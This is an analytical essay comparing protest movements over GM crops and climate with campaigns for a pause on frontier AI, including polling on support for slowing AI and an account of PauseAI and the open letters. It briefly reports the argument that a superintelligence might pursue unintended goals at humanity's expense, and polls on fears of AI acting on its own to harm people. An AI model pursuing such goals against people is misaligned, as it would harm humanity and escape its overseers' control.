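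A few organisations were enough because universities ran both projects and had little money at stake. Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies with large investments to protect. If so, the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did more of the leading research. Even in geoengineering, not everyone stopped. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up with $750,000 in venture capital, released a few grams of sulphur from balloons in Mexico. An independent researcher in Britain made two small launches with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

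### What campaigners could press in the case of AI

Harrison studied GM crops to find out whether protest could bring about a unilateral pause on AI, led by the United States, within about five years. In 2023 he concluded that this was possible but difficult. The public was worried about AI, small protests were already getting into the news, and campaigners against GM crops had beaten a rich industry. But no political party in power supported the campaign for an AI pause, and he thought this outweighed the reasons for optimism.

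A pause has since gained named supporters in Congress through the Sanders–Casar bill, though they have much less power than a party in government. Harrison's comparison of the two industries is now badly out of date. He thought AI companies were probably spending less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had, which was more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. A reader pointed to $957 million of American technology lobbying in 2023 alone, although only part of it concerned AI.

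He also advised campaigners to accuse particular companies of an injustice, as GM protesters did with Monsanto, because arguments about the probability of extinction rarely get people to protest. He recommended alliances with artists and warned against sabotaging computer chip supplies. This advice is based on about ten hours of reading on social movements, so it deserves less weight than his history of GM crops.

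Consumers have less power over AI than they had over GM food. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM ingredients and could easily buy something else, whereas many people find AI useful and often get it free. Harrison adds that AI developers were willing to lose money for years, so a boycott would not have worried them much. That argument is weaker now that developers sell to businesses on a large scale. But a business that leaves one developer will probably go to another, which would not reduce the training of new models.

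AI also has no close equivalent of the supermarket. An app store or a cloud computing company could refuse to carry a model, but the largest of these companies also build AI or invest in it. Governments can block a product, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023, but downloads of software that disguises a user's location then rose by 400%. The ban also did not restrict training.

Local permits offer more, at least where AI needs land and electricity, and opposition to data centres has already produced local moratoriums. A town has a much weaker claim to regulate the training itself. Cambridge could act because its residents lived beside the laboratory and shared its sewers, whereas a loss of control over AI would threaten the neighbours no more than anyone else. Harrison expects AI companies would leave a state that restricted training. Biogen accepted strict rules to be near two universities.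 AI companies may also be reluctant to leave the places where their researchers live, but they can put their computers almost anywhere.

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, which gives campaigners a clearer target. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Outside protest can also shift power within a company. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German pharmaceutical firms, found that the movement against biotechnology weakened the executives who championed the technology, divided the leadership and made investment look riskier. Some firms then shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. Research that leaves one country can continue in another, so a similar success against one AI developer might mostly help its competitors.

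*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a short pause within the United States could work because most frontier development happens there, but that a longer one would need global enforcement. The gene-splicing pause shows that competing researchers can all stop for several months without a law. However, they had a common funder, which could enforce the guidelines that followed. No single funder has that power over the AI companies, so a joint pause would depend on the companies keeping their word or on a government enforcing the pause.

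## Disrupting daily life: climate protest, the laws of 2019 and the reaction

European shoppers could give up GM soya without noticing, but climate campaigners wanted governments to phase out fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy. In 2018 and 2019 new groups in Britain, the United States and Germany tried to make governments act by disrupting ordinary life. They blocked bridges, occupied a politician's office and skipped school. In June 2019 Britain became the first major economy to make net-zero emissions a legal target, meaning that by 2050 it would emit no more greenhouse gas than it removed from the air. By late 2026 Britain's main opposition party wanted to repeal that law, and the United States had already repealed much of its own largest climate law.

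### Britain, from October 2018 to June 2019

The net-zero target amended the Climate Change Act of 2008, which also began with a campaign, though a much more conventional one. Two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted a climate bill in 2005, and Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) reports that 412 members of Parliament (MPs) came to support it. The Labour government resisted until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the bill to improve his party's image. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the act and five Conservatives voted against.

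The act required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. It created an independent adviser, the Climate Change Committee, and allowed ministers to change the target by a short order if climate science or international policy had developed significantly. In 2016 the committee advised that Britain would eventually need a tougher target but should not set one yet. On 8 October 2018 the UN's panel of climate scientists published a report on the risks of more than 1.5°C of warming, and a week later the governments in London, Edinburgh and Cardiff asked the committee when Britain should reach net zero (Carbon Brief, *In-depth*, 2019).

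Extinction Rebellion declared its "rebellion" outside Parliament on 31 October, 16 days after that request. It demanded that the government tell the truth about climate change, cut emissions to net zero by 2025, and create a citizens' assembly to lead on climate policy. Its supporters blocked five London bridges in November. Between 15 and 25 April 2019 they occupied four sites in central London, many of them hoping to be arrested. Police had made 1,088 arrests before the protests ended, according to Envirotech Online's *What Is Extinction Rebellion?*

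Politicians responded within days. Activists met the mayor of London and the environment secretary, Michael Gove, who promised net zero but gave no date (Sierra Club's *Climate Activists Are Rebelling. Are Politicians Finally Listening?*). On 1 May the House of Commons approved a non-binding Labour motion declaring a climate emergency. A Reuters article, republished as the World Economic Forum's *UK activists are inspiring a 'climate spring' of action across the world*, describes the declaration as a response to the protests, which is hard to dispute because no official process was leading towards one.

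The committee published its advice the next day. It recommended net zero by 2050, at a cost of 1–2% of GDP a year, and judged 2050 the "earliest credible date" for most sectors (CCCEP's *Urgent response needed from UK Government on net-zero emissions* (2019)). This effectively rejected Extinction Rebellion's date of 2025. Prime Minister Theresa May accepted the recommendation on 12 June. MPs approved the change without a vote on 24 June, and it took effect three days later.

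Extinction Rebellion's *Act Now* (2020) lists the 2050 target among the immediate political effects of the group's April protests. But the committee had been working on its advice for six months and would very probably have recommended something similar without the protests. The protests could more plausibly have affected how quickly ministers accepted the advice. A YouGov poll that week found that more people named climate change among the country's top three issues than at any time in at least a decade. Some of that rise may have come from the school strikes and from a David Attenborough documentary shown during the blockades. Theresa May also had her own reason to act quickly. She had announced her resignation in May, and Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, describes the target as part of the prime minister's legacy.

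Charlie Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of specific British emissions targets in 2019 by 40 to 70 percentage points. He thinks Extinction Rebellion helped persuade local authorities to bring their net-zero dates forward from 2050 to 2030, and brought the national law forward by one to three years. Such an estimate depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose that without the protests the law had a 35% chance of passing by the end of June 2019 and an 85% chance by the end of 2022, and that the protests raised these to 85% and 95%. The effect would be 50 points at the first deadline but only 10 at the second. For the national law, Harrison's range seems defensible only with the early deadline. It fits the local targets better, because the committee had not recommended anything like 2030.

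Extinction Rebellion therefore got a declaration without legal force and a target 25 years later than it wanted. It also got a citizens' assembly, set up by six parliamentary committees, that could only give advice. The target did not cut emissions by itself. The Committee on Climate Change warned in its advice that existing policies were too weak even for the old goal of 80%, and it had reported in February that the government was falling short in 15 of 18 areas, such as insulating homes and planting trees.

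### The Green New Deal and the Inflation Reduction Act

American campaigners had no national climate law to amend. On 13 November 2018, a week after the Democrats won control of the House of Representatives, the Sunrise Movement, a youth group, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker. Police arrested 51 people. The protesters wanted a committee to draft a Green New Deal, a plan to move the economy off fossil fuels within about ten years while guaranteeing everyone a job. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to the House, joined them and brought a lot of press attention. Pelosi set up a climate committee, but without the power to write legislation.

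In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Green New Deal as a nonbinding resolution with Senator Edward Markey, who had introduced the nuclear freeze resolution in the House 37 years earlier. The Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, called a vote in March because he expected it to embarrass the Democrats. No senator voted in favour and 57 voted against. The other 43 voted "present" in protest at the lack of hearings, so the result shows very little about how many senators supported the plan.

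Republican support for the Green New Deal fell as the plan became better known. In December 2018, 82% of registered voters had heard nothing about it. When researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described the plan without saying who had proposed it, 81% supported it, including 64% of Republicans. By April 2019, Republican support had fallen to 44%, and Republicans who had heard more about the plan liked it less. The campaign had made the plan widely known, and many Republicans now saw it as a Democratic idea.

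The campaign had more influence within the Democratic Party. Joe Biden distanced himself from the Green New Deal, but in 2020 he appointed Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash, to a task force on climate policy. His proposed climate spending then rose from $1.7 trillion over ten years to $2 trillion over four. Congress eventually passed a much smaller package, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which contained about $370 billion for energy and climate, largely as tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories. The act left out the job guarantee and required the government to offer oil and gas leases before it could offer new offshore wind leases. These terms helped win over Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia who had blocked a larger bill. The Senate passed the act 51 to 50, with every Republican opposed.

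Sunrise probably deserves some credit for making climate a high priority for Democrats when they had a single chance to pass a large spending bill. It deserves less credit for the contents of the act, because Congress had subsidised wind and solar power through tax credits for decades, and a Democratic government might well have expanded them without a Green New Deal.

### School strikes in Germany

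The best statistical evidence on climate protest comes from Germany, where pupils skipped classes on Fridays during 2019 to demand faster cuts in emissions. Their movement, Fridays for Future, followed the example of the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg. Most of the strikers were too young to vote. *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the strikers changed how adults voted.

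The researchers collected the dates and places of nearly 4,000 protests. Since many strikers travelled to a nearby city, they used mobile phone data to estimate how many more people than usual from each county went to a place with a protest that day. They compared this with the change in each county's vote for the Green Party since the previous election of the same type. An increase of one standard deviation in protest participation was associated with an extra 0.76 percentage points for the Greens, who had averaged 15.4% before, or 380 votes in a county where 50,000 people vote.

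Counties with more strikers might have been moving toward the Greens anyway, so Fabel and colleagues also used rain on the day of the first global strike, 15 March 2019, to estimate the strikes' effect, as earlier researchers had done for the Tea Party rallies. This method gave a smaller gain of 0.43 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.85. A more standard version of the same calculation gave a larger but statistically insignificant figure. The rainfall evidence therefore supports the finding only weakly.

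Other details make the result more convincing. In a separate survey of about 76,000 people, local protests were linked to an intention to vote Green only among adults who lived with children, which would make sense if the strikers were persuading their parents. Turnout barely changed, so the Greens seem to have taken votes from other parties. Local newspapers printed about 9% more on climate where protest was stronger. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) also found that the strikes increased support for Green parties in the 2019 European Parliament elections.

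Comparisons between counties cannot show how much the strikes changed Germany as a whole. The share of Germans who named the environment as one of the most pressing issues rose from about 10% to almost 60% during 2019, after staying around 4% between 2000 and 2018. Policy changed much less. On 20 September, the day of the largest strike, the government agreed on a carbon price that would start at €10 a tonne. The starting price rose to €25 only after the Greens, who were in opposition nationally but shared power in many states, used their position in the upper house to demand more. Votes for a party with some power in the legislature could affect policy more directly than the marches could.

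Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, measured attitudes instead of votes. They compared people who happened to answer a large, year-round national survey just before a big protest with people who answered just after. Across 17 protests between 2016 and 2020, the share who were concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks afterwards. The increase was 1.0 points after school strikes and 1.6 points after civil disobedience such as blocking coal mines, a difference that could easily be chance. Right-leaning respondents became more concerned too. The increase was smaller when more people were already worried, which suggests that a movement does most of its persuading early on.

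Later blockades by another German group, Last Generation, had no clear effect. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, compared cities with and without a blockade in 2022, but he had only 29 usable protests and about 1,000 interviews in the affected cities. His estimate for Green Party support is consistent with anything from a loss of five points to a gain of seven. He also found that environmental concern rose a day or two before the protests, perhaps because the same news stirred both the public and the activists. This is a problem for any comparison of opinion before and after a protest, but less so for the global school strikes, whose organisers fixed the dates well in advance.

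People can grow more worried about climate change while turning against climate protesters. In Germany, support for the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023 (Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades*). A climate strike in Berlin before the early 2025 election drew 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with about 20,000 before the previous election (Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*).

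### Laws against the protesters

The British government responded to disruptive protest by making it much riskier. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act of 2022 set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance. The Public Order Act of 2023 made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to objects or each other in a way that could cause serious disruption. It also made it a crime to interfere with roads, railways and other key infrastructure. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years in prison for planning the M25 blockade, which seems to have slightly raised support for Friends of the Earth. The Court of Appeal later reduced the sentences to between two and a half and four years.

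Extinction Rebellion announced at the start of 2023 that it would move away from public disruption, and Just Stop Oil, the other main British group, ended its campaign of direct action in 2025. Just Stop Oil said it had won, because the new Labour government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences. Labour had other reasons for that policy, though, and the prospect of years in prison also gave activists reason to stop. Even so, a movement can lose public sympathy and its favourite tactic while a version of its demand becomes government policy.

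### How net zero became a party issue

No MP forced a vote on the net-zero target in 2019, but 93 voted against the next stage in June 2026.

A Conservative government adopted Britain's 2050 net zero target and in 2021 passed a further law for a 78% cut in emissions by 2035. The party began to retreat in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new petrol cars. Its next leader, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned the 2050 target in 2025 and that October promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Theresa May called this a "catastrophic mistake" that broke a 17-year consensus, The Independent reported. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party that was then leading the polls, had also promised to drop net zero.

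The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the act raises energy bills and drives industry out of Britain. Carbon Brief disputes this, citing evidence that expensive gas was the main cause of high bills. Energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and voters were looking for someone to blame. The timing also counts against the idea that disruptive protest ended the consensus, since the Conservatives were still tightening targets two years after the London blockades. Unpopular protesters may have made it easier to attack climate policy, but the cost of living gave its opponents a much better argument.

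Votes in Parliament on climate policy now follow party lines. In February 2026 all 98 Conservatives and all eight Reform MPs who voted opposed tightening the country's emissions trading scheme (Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 425* (2026)). In June the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, asked Parliament to approve a limit on emissions for 2038 to 2042, equivalent to a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels. Parliament had barely discussed the previous limit, according to Cooper's *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* (2026). This time the House of Lords voted 61 to 60 for a motion regretting the effect on energy prices, but the motion did not block the limit. The Commons then approved it by 329 to 93 (TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026)), with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens in favour and the Conservatives and Reform against (Holder's *'A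 decisive moment'* (2026)).

A separate Overton window for each party describes this situation better than a single national one. Suppose two parties have equal numbers of voters, and 60% of each support a policy. If support then rises to 90% in one party and falls to 30% in the other, the national figure is still 60%, but politicians in the second party now risk their careers by backing the policy. In Britain, the priority voters give the environment has split in a similar way. Jacobs reports in *Burnham's climate dilemma* that slightly under a fifth of British voters ranked the environment among their top three issues in 2026. In August, the figure was 49% among Labour voters who might switch to the Greens and 6% among those who might switch to Reform.

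These figures put the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a difficult position. In late August he said there was "no change at all" to his climate commitment (Wingate (2026), in *Burnham affirms climate commitments*). But in September his government was still deciding whether to approve a gas field in the North Sea and an oil field in the North Atlantic, and whether to ease the rules that make carmakers sell more electric vehicles. By late November Mike Davis, head of the environmental think tank Green Alliance, was warning that a gap between Burnham's rhetoric and his decisions could lose Labour votes. The University of Manchester's *Abandoning net zero could backfire on Labour, new research warns* adds that most Reform voters do not necessarily oppose climate action, so their party's position may exaggerate how far the public has moved.

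In the United States, the Republicans, who had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, won power and repealed much of it. A law that President Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended tax credits for electric cars that September and set tight deadlines on those for wind and solar power. It kept support for nuclear power and batteries. Supporters of the 2022 act had hoped it would be protected because much of the new factory investment had gone to districts with Republican representatives. Four Republican senators wrote to their leader defending the credits, but three of them then voted for the bill, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50.

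Britain's net-zero law has lasted longer, partly because its opponents have not yet won an election. It was also easy to pass, because a target for 2050 required almost nothing of ministers in 2019. Most of the disputes came later, when the government had to make rules about cars and heating. A pause on frontier AI would immediately cost a few rich companies money, and they could start lobbying for repeal the same day. It would also lack the factories and subsidies that gave some Republicans a reason to defend the climate credits, though workers who feared losing their jobs to AI might defend a pause if they saw it as protecting them.

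## What the public thinks about slowing or pausing AI

A pause on frontier AI would have rich opponents from the start, so a politician who backed one would want to know how many voters favoured it and how much they cared. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, run in late September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

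In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The parties hardly differed on the importance of human control, but Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China, which President Trump had given as his reason for opposing a slowdown. Slightly under half of all adults called that competition highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control.

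On 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most people who want AI to move more slowly do not want it to stop. Most Americans in its poll still worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

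### How opinion has changed

The longest useful polling series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans whether AI makes them more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 9% between December 2022 and June 2026.

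Other measures suggest that opinion of AI kept getting worse after 2023. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which the share of respondents with negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Universities have paid for several other repeated surveys, including those by Quinnipiac, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and Rutgers, which published *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The polling company Gallup (2026) has tracked trust in businesses that use AI.

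| View | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
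| Angry about AI | Rutgers | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Several of these changes are small enough to be partly chance, but all five are towards greater unease. People were also using AI more. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Familiarity may soften opinion slightly, but 63% of heavy users still told Annenberg that the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who did not use AI.

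It is hard to tell whether support for a pause has grown, because pollsters have changed the question. In April 2023 about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Verasight's summer 2025 survey, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, found that 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. In September 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 68% of voters backed the Sanders–Casar bill (*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The later questions offered a reason for the pause or a condition for ending it, which could account for the whole increase.

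Most of this polling is American. In 2023, GovAI, a research organisation, found broad agreement in Europe and the United States that AI requires careful management. In the United States, 91% agreed, up from 83% in 2018. Brookings cites another 2023 survey in which 29% of British respondents and 23% of Americans felt nervous about AI, while 17% in each country felt hopeful. The British seem at least as uneasy as Americans, but neither question shows whether they would accept a pause. There is little comparable polling from China, whose government would have to agree to a mutual halt.

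### Why "slow", "pause" and "ban" get different answers

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter appeared, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. The question gave only the letter's side of the argument, and some people complained that it was leading.

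YouGov tested this a few days later by randomly giving 1,000 people one of three versions of the question. When the question did not mention the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, the split was 61% to 19%. It was 60% to 20% when the question added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous social and economic benefits. Only about 330 people answered each version, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The critics' argument may have had an effect too small for the test to detect, but it clearly did not destroy support.

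The alternatives offered make a much bigger difference. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research proved that such systems would be safe. This is a pause, since it would end once that condition was met, though AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) calls it a ban.

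| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or safety guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Campaigners and opponents could both truthfully cite this survey, because support for a temporary ban depended on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by nearly four to one, with 63% in favour. When the alternative was guardrails, they rejected the ban by three to one, and only 21% chose it. At least two thirds of those who preferred a ban to no regulation therefore did not prefer it to guardrails. Even among Democrats, only 26% chose the ban over guardrails.

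Guardrails were more popular than both alternatives, so a legislator who wants to look tough on AI has little electoral reason to support a pause. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the ban, because AIPI described guardrails that would stop AI from evading human control and did not ask respondents to consider whether developers know how to build them. If voters came to believe that building them would take years, some who chose guardrails might prefer a pause in the meantime.

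Support is highest when a question mentions neither a downside nor an alternative. Earlier in the AIPI survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Taken literally, that statement calls for a conditional halt to the development of superintelligence, but the result may overstate support for one because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they give up nothing by doing so.

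Polls from 2023 collected by AI Impacts, a research group, show support falling as the proposal gets stronger. Given a choice between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up, 82% of respondents chose to go slowly. When asked whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 62% agreed. After reading arguments for and against a pause on AI research, 51% of the 2,444 adults polled by the research organisation Rethink Priorities supported it and 25% opposed it. Different pollsters asked these questions, so the differences are not due to wording alone.

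Researchers have begun to treat slowing and banning as separate attitudes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI with three questions and support for bans with another three. The bans cover AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentience in robots and other AI systems. Averaging the three ban questions may hide some disagreement, because a person could oppose making machines that feel pain without wanting AI research to slow down.

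An argument about China might weaken support for a pause more than an argument about lost benefits, but the evidence is indirect. AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, and included the objection that China would continue without restrictions. Voters supported the idea by 55% to 26%, and Republicans by 49% to 33%. That is weak support for a measure much milder than a pause. AIPI did not ask anyone the question without the objection, so the poll does not show how much the objection reduced support.

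AIPI also found that 71% would rather keep powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintain a strategic advantage, while 17% would rather give developers the freedom to innovate. A unilateral pause could therefore force voters to choose between controlling AI and staying ahead of China, when most want both. In 1955 most Americans wanted their country to continue testing hydrogen bombs but would have accepted a halt that included the Soviet Union. The Verasight and AIPI questions about an AI halt did not specify what China would do. Pollsters would learn more by asking separately about a halt by the United States alone and one that included China.

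### How much voters care

AI was a minor issue for most voters at the start of 2026. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, but from a very low base.

One likely reason for the low ranking is that people expect AI to do more harm to society than to them personally. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults in the spring and found that 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, while 31% expected positive ones. Only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives, and 31% expected positive ones. Among people with jobs, 36% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay.

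AI may become a voting issue because of jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about equal shares of adults rated protecting workers and keeping AI under human control as highly important. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. People with this worry might support a slowdown, but a law that protected drivers and left frontier AI alone might also satisfy them. A campaign can have majority support without persuading the public of its main argument. For example, only a minority of Americans gave fallout as a reason to stop nuclear tests.

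Answers about human extinction seem especially unreliable. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone with the second concern should also have the first. Many respondents were probably reacting to whatever danger the pollster mentioned. 46% were concerned about AI causing human extinction, fewer than for nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics or climate change. The 73% that Quinnipiac reported in 2026 suggests that concern has grown a good deal, though the question was different.

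Younger people are more worried, and they tend to vote less. In the 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. The age gap is much smaller on regulation. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those aged 65 and over said the government had done too little.

Advocates of regulating AI have tried to show that supporting it could win votes. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for stricter rules, circulated a finding that 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks. But candidates also differ on taxes, immigration and abortion, so a Republican could sincerely give this answer and still vote for a Republican who opposes all AI regulation.

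Neither party had much to gain from the issue before the November 2026 midterm elections. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became prominent in major races. But people have many reasons to oppose a data centre, including higher electricity prices, so a vote against one is poor evidence of support for a pause. AIPI found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this is only a prediction.

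### Did opinion lead or follow?

The public favoured a slowdown long before the companies' leaders did. In August 2023, 72% of voters told YouGov and AIPI that they preferred to slow AI development. Concern about AI had grown rapidly since the previous December, while ChatGPT was spreading, the open letter appeared and prominent scientists warned about extinction. Polls taken months apart cannot show which mattered most. The open letter may have helped to raise concern, though 57% of respondents supported a pause even when YouGov did not mention the letter.

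Opinion on the pace of AI moved very little during 2026. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 16% that they were not sure (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). In early May, 71% said "too fast" in a YouGov poll for The Economist (2026). Three weeks later, 65% did (YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*). The share was 64% in the AP-NORC poll, two weeks after Amodei's announcement. Some of this variation probably comes from whether people could answer "not sure".

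A similar majority had supported a slowdown for three years before the executives acted, so they did not create it, and there is no sign that they enlarged it. Public opinion alone also cannot explain the timing. Warnings from insiders and a series of accidents came much closer to their decision to act. Public support may still have made it safer for executives and politicians to speak, which would fit Overton's view that politicians follow more than they lead.

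Republicans may have since begun to follow their president. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In September, after Trump had opposed a slowdown, the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%. The two pollsters may not count the same people as Republicans, so the 14-point Republican drop could be smaller than it looks. But Republican support for the Green New Deal also fell once the plan became known as a Democratic idea, and support for a pause, whose best-known sponsor is Bernie Sanders, could easily fall for the same reason.

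## The campaigns for an AI pause: demands, methods and size

Most Americans have wanted AI development to slow down since at least 2023, but very few have protested about it. Campaigners for a pause try to turn that opinion into pressure on companies and politicians. They disagree about whether asking for a complete halt helps, and many people who march with them have other concerns.

### Three statements and a book

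The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

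No leading laboratory paused, and no government stepped in. A company that paused alone would have fallen behind its competitors, and the institute could not make them all pause together. The limit was also hard to apply, because developers do not know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so it could appear to comply without giving anything up. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months ended. The gene-splicing scientists of 1974 did get a voluntary pause, but they asked for much less.

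Some people who already feared AI also disliked the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign and wrote in Time that he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected present harms, such as the exploitation of workers.

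The letter did encourage later campaigners. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls in *Overton window shift amnesia* that she began asking AI safety experts about a pause because the idea polled so well after the letter appeared.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed. Signing was easy for them because it required no change from them, but their names made it harder for politicians to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

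Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a far more drastic demand in their September 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a treaty that would put anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 under international monitoring. They argue that developers cannot choose a model's goals directly and can only train it until it behaves well, so a superintelligence might end up with goals that nobody intended and pursue them at humanity's expense.

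A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed, including the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The ban would leave existing models alone, which may explain why it attracted such different people. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed this one.

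### The organisations and how they work

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group. It wants a binding international treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI, and it does not ask any country to stop alone. By mid-2026 it had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The French chapter, the first to fund itself, had more than a hundred paying members.

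PauseAI had done all this on less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year for the whole network, and it expected to run out of money in October 2026. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that $300,000 a year would keep it going and that $3.5 million a year would pay for its first advertising campaigns. They were appealing for donations, so they had reason to stress the group's achievements and low spending.

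PauseAI's volunteers spend much of their time contacting legislators. They use software that lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute, and the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach.

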